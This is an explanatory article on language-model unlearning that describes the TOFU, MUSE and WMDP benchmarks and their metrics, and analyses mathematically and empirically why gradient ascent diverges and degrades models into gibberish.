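# Gradient-ascent divergence and bounded-loss alternatives in language-model unlearning

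## What likelihood-lowering unlearning tries to do, and how it is tested

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The idea predates large language models, but these models made it more pressing because they memorize some of their training text. That text may include a private person's details, pages of a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also oblige companies to delete personal data on request. A company could delete the examples and retrain the model from scratch, but doing this for every request would cost far too much. Researchers therefore look for ways to edit the trained model that have nearly the same effect but take much less compute.

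Many of these edits lower the likelihood of the unwanted text, meaning the probability that the model would produce it. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on that text and often makes the model produce gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and its successors change the loss function so that the updates weaken once the text has become unlikely.

### Likelihood and loss

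A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The likelihood of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, or prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the response's likelihood, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

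If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer's likelihood is 0.1 and its loss is 2.30 (using natural logarithms), or 0.77 per token. If unlearning lowers only the last probability, from 0.25 to 0.01, the likelihood falls to 0.004 and the loss rises to 5.52, or 1.84 per token. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every token has probability 1, but it has no maximum, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

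Long responses have low likelihoods simply because the likelihood is a product of token probabilities, and each extra token multiplies it by another number below 1. A common correction is to raise the likelihood to the power $1/|y|$, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, this mean drops from 0.46 to 0.16.

### The objective, and the model it is supposed to imitate

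*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem using two datasets and two models. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The original model was trained on both sets before any unlearning, while the retrained model was never trained on the forget set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the original model, after unlearning, behaves like the retrained one.

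Most methods turn this into a single optimization problem, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over examples. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the unwanted text becomes less likely; gradient ascent just uses the log-likelihood itself. The second term protects what should remain, usually through the ordinary prediction loss on retained text, though some methods penalize departures from the original model's output instead. The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the balance. At zero, nothing in the objective discourages damage to the rest of the model. At a very high value, the original model hardly changes and the unwanted text stays.

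This formula does not include the retrained model, which is the target of unlearning. The forget loss rewards ever lower likelihood, but a model that has never read a text still gives it some ordinary probability. For example, it can guess that a novelist writes historical fiction without having heard of her. An unlearning run can therefore stop short of the target or go well past it, and a good metric has to detect both errors. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no consensus on which metrics to use. They also pointed out that a model that answers "I don't know" to every question does well, in a sense, on forgetting but is useless for anything else.

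Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) picked them as the most cited and used for *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework that combines unlearning methods and tests. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers first teach a model the forget set by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, and then try to remove it. For WMDP, they start from a publicly available model and target knowledge it picked up during pretraining, the long first phase of training on web-scale text. As a result, TOFU and MUSE have a model retrained without the forget set for comparison, but WMDP does not.

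### TOFU: invented authors

The cleanest of the three settings comes from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They invented 200 authors so that they would know where a model's knowledge of each one came from. For each author, they gave GPT-4 a set of fixed attributes (birthplace, year of birth, gender, genre, the parents' occupations, words for the book titles) and asked for 20 question-answer pairs. Fixing the attributes mattered because, in a trial run of 50 authors with a looser prompt, GPT-4 put most births between 1970 and 1980 and kept using the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" in book titles. These patterns could have let pretraining knowledge leak into the test.

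The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs to produce the original models. The forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs), and the remaining authors form the retain set. The retrained models are produced by the same fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which takes little enough compute to do for every experiment.

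One of the measures is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that also occur, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about fictitious people before fine-tuning and 0.98 after. The score was well above zero before fine-tuning because an answer can match the reference in wording that has nothing to do with the fact in question. Dorna and colleagues tested how well ROUGE detects knowledge, using 30 models that had learned TOFU's 10 per cent forget set and 30 that had not. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscored a randomly chosen one without it about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

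Maini and colleagues therefore built their main measure of forgetting on a comparison between right and wrong answers. The **truth ratio** for a question $q$ is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The truth ratio divides the average length-corrected probability of five wrong answers, $\hat a_j$, by the length-corrected probability of a correct one, $\tilde a$. GPT-4 wrote all six. The correct answer is a paraphrase of the training answer, because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training. For an invented author called Carmen Montenegro, the correct answer says her genre is historical fiction, and a wrong answer with nearly the same wording says it is romance. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase gets 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model still gives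 the correct answer a higher probability. If the paraphrase also drops to 0.1, the ratio is 1, and the correct answer is no more probable than the wrong ones are on average.

A low truth ratio on the forget set suggests remaining knowledge, but no single value is ideal because some true answers are easier to guess than others. The target is therefore the distribution of truth ratios that the retrained model produces on the same questions. **Forget quality** measures how closely the unlearned model matches that distribution, using the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. Higher values are better, up to a maximum of 1. A value below the conventional threshold of 0.05 is taken as evidence that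 the models differ and the unlearning has failed. Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on everything with one that had never trained on the 10 per cent forget set, and got a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$. When they compared two models trained on the same retained authors, using questions about those authors, the p-value was 0.90.

A forget quality p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference between the two distributions, not that none exists. The test also detects smaller differences when there are more questions. By the standard approximation, the gap between the distributions must reach about 0.30 for the test to detect it on the 40 questions of the 1 per cent split, but only about 0.10 on the 400 questions of the 10 per cent split. Forget quality is therefore not directly comparable across splits. The calculation also uses only the probabilities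 of prewritten answers, not text that the model generates.

**Model utility** measures how well the model retains what it should not forget. Maini and colleagues evaluate the unlearned model on three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set they compute three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall, and the truth ratio converted to $\max(0,\,1-R_{\text{truth}})$ so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, and the aim is to keep it from falling below the original model's score. A single very low score greatly reduces the harmonic mean. With eight scores at 0.8 and one at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71, but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

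### MUSE: books and news

TOFU's forget sets are small and consist of short answers, and the whole dataset has about 0.15 million tokens. *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses long running text to test something closer to a real request from a publisher or novelist. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million, and a held-out set that no model trains on. In its Books corpus, the forget set is 1.1 million tokens from the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan-written wiki about the same stories. The Books split is harder because the novels and the wiki overlap in subject, so a method has to remove the books while keeping general knowledge about them.

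As in TOFU, the model learns the forget set through fine-tuning. For News, the researchers started from Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles were published. For Books, they started from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data excluded the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone. They also set aside separate retained text for methods with a retain term, so that no method trains on the passages used to measure its utility. In TOFU, by contrast, the retain term and the utility score draw on the same authors.

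**VerbMem** measures word-for-word memory. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the true one using the ROUGE-L F1 score, which combines recall with a penalty for superfluous words. **KnowMem** measures knowledge of the content. GPT-4 wrote questions that only a reader of a given excerpt could answer, each with a short answer copied verbatim from the text, and KnowMem is the average ROUGE score of the model's replies. Lee and colleagues compute it on the forget set, where lower is better, and on the retain set, where it is MUSE's measure of utility and higher is better.

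**PrivLeak** asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. It rests on membership inference, a kind of attack that exploits the lower loss models have on text they trained on. For each passage the attack looks at the tokens the model found least likely, a statistic by the name of Min-K% Prob, and uses it to tell forget-set passages from held-out ones. The result is an AUC. As Lee and colleagues score it, an AUC near 0 means that forget-set passages look much more familiar to the model than held-out ones, about 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable, and near 1 means the forget-set passages look strangely unfamiliar. PrivLeak compares this with the retrained model:

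$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The ideal PrivLeak value is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 per cent of it on either side. A large negative value means under-unlearning, where traces of training are still detectable. A large positive value means over-unlearning, where the loss on the forget set is so abnormally high that it reveals the model was trained on that text. On News the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, so PrivLeak can range from −100 per cent to about +113 per cent. Of all the metrics here, it measures over-unlearning most directly, but it is not very robust. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which a model that had passed on PrivLeak failed after quantization, a routine step that stores the parameters at lower precision and adds no information about the forget set.

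On MUSE, every method starts from the original model's scores, and the target is the retrained model's scores. The ROUGE-based scores below range from 0 to 100, and PrivLeak is given as a percentage.

| Metric | News, original | News, retrained | Books, original | Books, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbMem, forget set | 58.4 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| KnowMem, forget set | 63.9 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
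| KnowMem, retain set | 55.2 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 74.5 |
| PrivLeak | −99.8 | 0 | −57.5 | 0 |

The retrained model, which has never read the articles, still scores 33.1 on questions about them. Lee and colleagues start from the principle that an unlearned model should match the retrained one on any measure, yet their results table marks lower VerbMem and KnowMem scores on the forget set as better without limit. These two standards conflict once a score falls below the retrained model's. By the table's standard, 0 on the questions is the best possible score, but it is further from the retrained model's score than 25 is, and a model that outputs only junk also gets 0. Small differences from the retrained model's score deserve little weight in either direction, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 26.8 to 39.5.

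The remaining two of MUSE's six criteria track how utility changes as the News forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and as four removal requests arrive one after another.

### WMDP: biosecurity and cybersecurity

The third benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), instead tests whether a model has lost a dangerous skill, wherever it came from. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so academics and technical consultants wrote multiple-choice questions about its precursors, neighbouring topics and components. The questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that the gain in safety from unlearning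 chemistry would outweigh the damage to general ability.

The methods never train on the questions. The biology forget set contains the PubMed research papers that the question writers worked from. The cybersecurity forget set contains GitHub passages that the researchers found with search terms such as "firmware extraction". They kept only passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but their own method worked better with unrelated material, because text close to the forget set tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. The retain set in WMDP therefore resembles the forget set far less than it does in TOFU or in MUSE's News corpus, and it gives a method little information for distinguishing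 dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

**WMDP accuracy** is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Each question has four options, and the evaluator takes the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability as the model's answer. The ideal score after unlearning is 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A score well below that would be suspicious, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them so consistently. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

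A model so damaged that it answers "A" to every question also scores near 25 per cent on WMDP, the same as chance. The control for this is **MMLU**, a general knowledge test in the same four-option format. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing again yields 25 per cent. Higher is better, and an unlearned model should keep the original model's score. If accuracy falls to chance on WMDP but holds steady on MMLU, the model can still answer multiple-choice questions and has lost something more specific.

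The overall MMLU score is poorly suited to detecting damage near the forget set. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) audits the test's 14,042 questions and finds that the score combines distinct abilities. A subject with 100 questions, the minimum in the test, makes up 0.7 per cent of the total, so a fall in that subject from 60 per cent to guessing would lower the overall score by only a quarter of a percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore report the closest subjects separately: virology, college biology, computer security and college computer science. Because multiple choice does not measure fluency, they also use MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies in a conversation of several turns.

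WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. The knowledge came from an unknown number of documents scattered through the pretraining data, and someone would have to find them all and pretrain the model again without them. The PubMed and GitHub texts are only a sample of the subject, not a list of what the model read. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still unlearns directly from the pretrained Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B and judges the result by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. Forget quality and PrivLeak can't be used here because both require a retrained model. The 25 per cent accuracy target is used instead, on the assumption that a model trained without the dangerous texts would have to guess. That target is probably too strict, because a model that knew ordinary biology well could rule out some wrong options.

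## Why gradient ascent diverges and ends in gibberish

### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent entered language-model unlearning as a privacy tool. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, wanted to honour deletion requests without retraining, and they did it by flipping the sign of the ordinary training procedure. Training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the prediction loss, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent moves them the other way on the forget set, so the loss rises. Later papers usually write it as a loss to minimize:

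$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Jang and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using 200-token passages from the pretraining data that are fairly easy to extract. They stopped each run once two measures, memorization accuracy and extraction likelihood, had both fallen to their average levels for text outside the training data. Memorization accuracy is the share of a passage's tokens that the model ranks first given the true text before them. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token sequences in the model's continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage, averaged over starting points. When the largest model unlearned 32 passages at once, its memorization accuracy fell from 93.4 to 31.0 per cent, while its average accuracy on nine language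 tasks fell only from 52.3 to 51.9 per cent.

The smallest model came out much worse. Its average score on the same tasks fell from 43.4 to 39.9, its dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 38 to 1,986. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this rise means the model gave ordinary English tokens about a fiftieth of their former probability. The paper concluded that larger models are strong unlearners, but the failure that later work studied already appears in its results.

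Gradient ascent rests on the premise, as Zhang and colleagues put it, that the original model learned the forget set by lowering its loss on that data, so raising the loss should approximately revert the learning. This is right for one small step on one example. Training takes the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and an ascent step then adds $\eta\nabla L(\theta_1)$. Because the parameters moved only slightly in between, the two gradients are nearly equal, and the model ends up very close to where it began.

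Over a whole training run, the argument is much weaker. Training lowered the loss on the forget and retain sets together, and each update depended on parameters that both sets had already shaped, so ascent on the forget set alone does not retrace those updates. Fully reversing fine-tuning would also remove too much. On TOFU, it would erase what the model learned about all 200 invented authors, whereas the retrained model has still learned about at least 180 of them. Even if a run passed through the right parameters, nothing in the loss would make it stop there.

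### The push on a single token

The missing stopping point shows up in the derivative of the loss. A model first gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, known as a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $y$ be the token that comes next in the forget text. Its loss is

$$-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

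The first term has derivative $-1$ with respect to the target's own logit and 0 with respect to any other. The second has derivative $p_k$ with respect to $z_k$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. Ascent moves each logit along this derivative, so the target's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other logit rises by $\eta p_k$.

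The push on the target is 0.1 at $p_y=0.9$, 0.5 at $p_y=0.5$, and 0.99 at $p_y=0.01$. Ordinary training has the same push in the opposite direction, so its updates shrink as the token becomes certain. Under ascent, the updates grow as the token becomes unlikely, so they are largest on text the model has already forgotten. The logarithm in the loss causes this growth. If the loss were $p_y$ itself, the push would be $p_y(1-p_y)$, which goes to zero as $p_y$ does. Taking the logarithm divides that push by $p_y$, leaving $1-p_y$.

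A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to see the effect. Suppose the model is about to name an invented author's genre and gives "historical" 0.90, "romance" 0.06, "crime" 0.03 and "travel" 0.01. Let the logits move freely, with a large learning rate of 2 so that the changes are visible. In the first step the logit of "historical" falls by 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, and that of "romance" rises by 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. Lowering a logit by 0.20 multiplies the token's unnormalized weight by $e^{-0.20}$, or 0.819, so 0.90 becomes 0.737. The other three become 0.068, 0.032 and 0.010. The four now sum to 0.847, and dividing by that sum gives "historical" a probability of 0.870. Repeating the calculation gives:

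| Step | "historical" | Push on it | "romance" | "crime" | "travel" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.13 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.18 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.27 | 0.183 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.46 | 0.335 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.209 | 0.79 | 0.642 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 1.57 |
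| 6 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 0.911 | 0.061 | 0.011 | 4.09 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 7.79 |

The first three steps lower the probability of "historical" by 0.17, and the next two lower it by 0.52. If a model that had never read about this author would guess "historical" one time in five, step 5 is the right place to stop. The probability is still more than twice that level at step 4 and falls to about a twelfth of it at step 6.

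The timing differs in real runs because Zhang and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. A small gradient early in the run can therefore still produce a full-sized step. The relative sizes of the examples' gradients still matter, because the examples in a batch share one update and those with the lowest probabilities contribute the most to it.

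### No finite optimum

From step 7 onwards, the push on "historical" is practically 1. As long as training continues, each step lowers its logit by about 2, raises the logit of "romance" by nearly 2, and increases the loss by about 4. A log-likelihood has no lower bound, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$ has no minimum where the updates could settle. The optimization therefore diverges, meaning that the parameters keep moving away from the original model and never reach a finite optimum.

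Zhang and colleagues show the same thing with actual parameters, in a toy classifier. It takes an input vector $x$, keeps one weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class $l$, and uses the products $\theta_l\cdot x$ as logits. For an example of class $l$ that the classifier has already unlearned, the gradient of the ascent loss with respect to $\theta_l$ is

$$(1-p_l)\,x\approx x$$

Every further step therefore subtracts about $\eta x$ from the same weight vector. After $t$ steps the weights have moved about $t\eta\lVert x\rVert$ in a straight line, although there was nothing left to forget. Zhang and colleagues prove this linear growth for two-class logistic regression under certain conditions, along with a much slower rate for NPO. They think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning, which aims to reverse an optimization, but they object to how fast gradient ascent diverges.

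*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) studies a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which, unlike a single-layer linear classifier, is a stack of fully connected layers like the feedforward layers inside a language model. Its lemma shows that if the loss goes to infinity under gradient ascent, the logit vector also grows without limit. This is because the loss equals $\log\sum_k e^{z_k-z_y}$, which can only become very large if some logit $z_k$ is far above the target's logit $z_y$.

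Their theorem shows that unbounded logits make either the last layer's weights or the gradient for those weights unbounded. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its weight matrix $W_L$ by the previous layer's output $a_{L-1}$. If $a_{L-1}$ stays bounded, unbounded logits require $\lVert W_L\rVert\to\infty$. The gradient for $W_L$ is the product of $p-e_y$ and $a_{L-1}$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary training, $p-e_y$ shrinks to zero as the model learns, which limits the gradient. Under ascent, the length of $p-e_y$ is at least $1-p_y$, which approaches 1, so if $a_{L-1}$ is unbounded, the gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps.

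The theorem assumes unbounded logits, which the lemma establishes only if the loss goes to infinity. Both concern an MLP trained by gradient ascent alone, with no retain loss. For language models, the evidence in *Stable Forgetting* is experimental. Garg and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small added matrices with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The weights and gradients still grew excessively, and far more in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers. They conclude that the ascent term is the main cause, and they address it by passing the added matrices through a bounded function.

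Gradient ascent breaks a model long before its weights grow large. Zhang and colleagues' runs on TOFU's 5 per cent split (Forget05) make ten passes over 200 question-answer pairs in batches of 32, or between 60 and 70 updates, at a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$. AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no single parameter should move by much more than 0.0007 over the whole run. Each parameter of the collapsed model is therefore almost the same as in the original, but the outputs change greatly because billions of these small shifts add up in the same direction. The theorems describe where ascent eventually leads, but the weight growth they predict is not needed to explain a collapse after about 60 steps.

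### From an unlikely token to broken text

A very high loss on the forget set doesn't by itself explain gibberish, because a model could in principle give the memorized answer almost no probability and still write a fluent wrong answer, as the retrained model tends to do. The output depends on which other tokens gain the probability that the memorized answer loses.

Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the target loses, other tokens gain. For a small step on free logits, the change for any token $j$ other than the target is

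$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\eta\Big(p_j+p_y-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The most likely alternative always gains probability. The others gain while $p_y$ is high, but once $p_y$ is low they lose probability unless they are nearly as likely as the top one. In the table, "crime" rises from 0.030 to 0.122 and then drops to 0.012, while "romance" ends at 0.986. Ren and Sutherland named this concentration the **squeezing effect** in their work on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it for a single ascent step in an "unconstrained feature model", a simplification that treats the inputs to the last layer as free variables rather than outputs of earlier layers. It also notes that gradient descent on a well-defined loss has convergence guarantees, whereas many ascent methods simply reverse the sign of the learning rate.

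The theory therefore covers only one step on one next-token distribution in a simplified model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly conjecture that, for whole sentences, the lost probability goes to responses that were already likely, and that these are mostly paraphrases of the answer the model should forget. To check this, they sampled many answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU and sorted them by probability into a top 20 per cent, a middle 40 and a bottom 40. A second language model judged the top group closest in meaning to the memorized answers. During gradient ascent, the probability of that group rose at first, then collapsed as the updates damaged the whole model.

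So squeezing at first causes under-forgetting, where the model stops reciting the sentence but still reveals the fact. This phase lasts longer under NPO, whose updates are gentler. When asked which language a fictitious writer uses, Li, Wang and colleagues' NPO model no longer produced the memorized sentence, but it replied "She mainly writes in English", which is correct. This experiment supports the conjecture for one small model on one benchmark. It tracks probabilities without isolating what changes them, so it can't show that softmax normalization alone is responsible.

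*ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in which token probabilities shift in two stages. First, the second-ranked token replaces the target as the most likely. Gradient ascent then suppresses the other high-ranking tokens too, until the probability is spread over random tokens and the output becomes gibberish. In Google's Gemma, which had put nearly all its probability on a single token, the probability skipped the first stage and went straight to random tokens.

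This last stage does not follow from the four-token example, where nothing pushes "romance" down and the distribution only gets sharper. One likely reason is that a forget set contains many texts. If another author in the set does write romance, ascent pushes "romance" down for that author, which can also lower it for the first author because the same parameters produce both answers. Jang and colleagues also thought that ascent makes the distribution more uniform, and they attributed the rise in perplexity to this. Squeezing therefore explains the start of a run better than its end.

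Li, Wang and colleagues give an example of the gibberish that gradient ascent can produce. They asked a model after gradient ascent about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents. In the training answer, his father is a mechanic and his mother a florist, but the model only repeated the word "always". This output doesn't show whether the model's probabilities were sharp or flat, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every position. Greedy decoding can repeat "always" whether the word has a probability of 0.9 or is barely ahead of thousands of others. Generation also feeds each token back in as input, so once a damaged model has written "always" twice, it has to continue from a context that hardly ever occurs in normal text.

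Damage to the forget answers spreads to other text because both depend on the same words and parameters. In the training answer, the sentence about the jobs of Nakamura's parents has thirteen words, but only "mechanic" and "florist" answer the question. The retrained model would still assign high probability to "worked as a" and "while his mother was a", so any loss of probability on those words is a mistake from the first step. The ascent loss applies the same formula to all thirteen words. The gradients on the predictable words start out small because their probabilities are close to 1, but they grow as those probabilities begin to fall.

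Li, Wang and colleagues use a formula from Ren and Sutherland that separates the causes. To first order, one update on a forget example $u$ changes the log-probability of another response $o$ by

$$\Delta\log\pi(o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(o)\,\mathcal{K}(o,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the forget example's logits, as derived above. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far the logits for the two texts depend on the same parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax. If two texts relied on entirely separate parameters, $\mathcal{K}$ would be zero and forgetting one would not affect the other. Two English answers about writers' families have much in common, so $\mathcal{K}$ is presumably large, and the push on one affects the other. The formula assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ stays nearly constant during training, which is reasonable for the first few steps but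 hard to defend once the model is collapsing. The formula therefore explains how the damage begins to spread better than how bad it gets.

Unlearning does not always end in gibberish. In one example, Jang and colleagues gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model the first 100 tokens of a publisher's list of addresses. The original model completed the rest word for word. After unlearning, it reproduced only about 3 per cent of the rest and drifted into "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." This makes no sense as a continuation, but it consists of English phrases. The model's average score on the nine tasks barely changed when it unlearned 32 such passages at once.

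### The trajectory on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent through whole runs on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, averaging over five random seeds. On the 1 per cent split (Forget01), they evaluated the model after every update. Forget quality peaked at the sixth of fewer than two dozen updates, then fell sharply. GradDiff peaked at the same step and also declined.

On Forget05 and Forget10, the forget quality of both methods peaked below the passing threshold of 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. Model utility under gradient ascent alone quickly dropped to zero. Meanwhile, the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, rose sharply on questions about the real world, and the answers turned to gibberish.

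Forget quality can fall while the model goes on forgetting, because it compares the model's distribution of truth ratios with that of a model retrained without the biographies. A model can miss that distribution on either side. Before unlearning, the correct answers are too probable relative to the wrong ones. A collapsed model gives all the answers tiny probabilities, and the ratios between them depend on how unlearning happened to damage the model, so they don't resemble the retrained model's.

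These results also directly test the idea that ascent reverses training. If it did, a run on Forget05 would at some point pass close to the retrained model and score near 1. Zhang and colleagues never observed this. But they evaluated the two larger splits only once per pass over the data, which is every six or seven updates on Forget05 and about twice as many on Forget10, so they could have missed a peak as brief as the one on Forget01. The statistical test is also stricter on the larger splits. The gap between Forget01 and the others is probably real, since larger forget sets mean more updates and more text to damage, but some of it comes from how it was measured.

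Gradient ascent can get close to the retrained model in simpler settings. Zhang and colleagues built a synthetic two-class task with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retained ones. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the model's predictions on the forget examples to a KL divergence of less than 0.005 from the retrained model's, a near-perfect match. But the model's predictions on the retained examples kept moving away from the retrained model's, even with a retain loss added.

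Unlearning can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. In under-forgetting, the model still shows knowledge of the forget set that the retrained model lacks. In over-forgetting, it assigns the forget set a lower probability than the retrained model does. Catastrophic collapse is damage to everything outside the forget set, including knowledge of the retained authors, general knowledge, and the ability to write a sentence. Under-forgetting and over-forgetting are opposite errors on the forget set, and collapse can accompany either.

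Jang and colleagues' individual runs show why the distinction is needed. In each of five runs, they had the 2.7-billion-parameter model forget a different set of 128 passages at once. They ended every run by the same rule, which required memorization accuracy to fall to 34.0 per cent or below. LAMBADA, one of the nine tasks, requires the model to predict the last word of a passage.

| Run | Memorization accuracy | LAMBADA | Average of nine tasks |
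|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.4 | 62.2 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 31.5 | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 58.9 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 22.9 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 48.4 |

Run 2 overshot the threshold by a wide margin and collapsed. Run 4 also collapsed, losing nearly 14 points on the average, while runs 1 and 3 lost between 2 and 3. Yet all three ended with almost exactly the same memorization accuracy, so by this measure run 4 had not forgotten too much. It may still have overshot in a way that the accuracy doesn't show, because accuracy depends only on whether the right token ranks first. A token that has slipped to second place counts the same as one whose probability has dropped a millionfold.

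### Why stopping early is an unreliable repair

Forget quality peaks and then falls, so stopping at the peak selects the best model that gradient ascent produces, but on Forget05 and Forget10 none of the models checked was good enough. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, which in effect gave every method the benefit of early stopping. Gradient ascent still did not reach a forget quality of 0.05 on either split.

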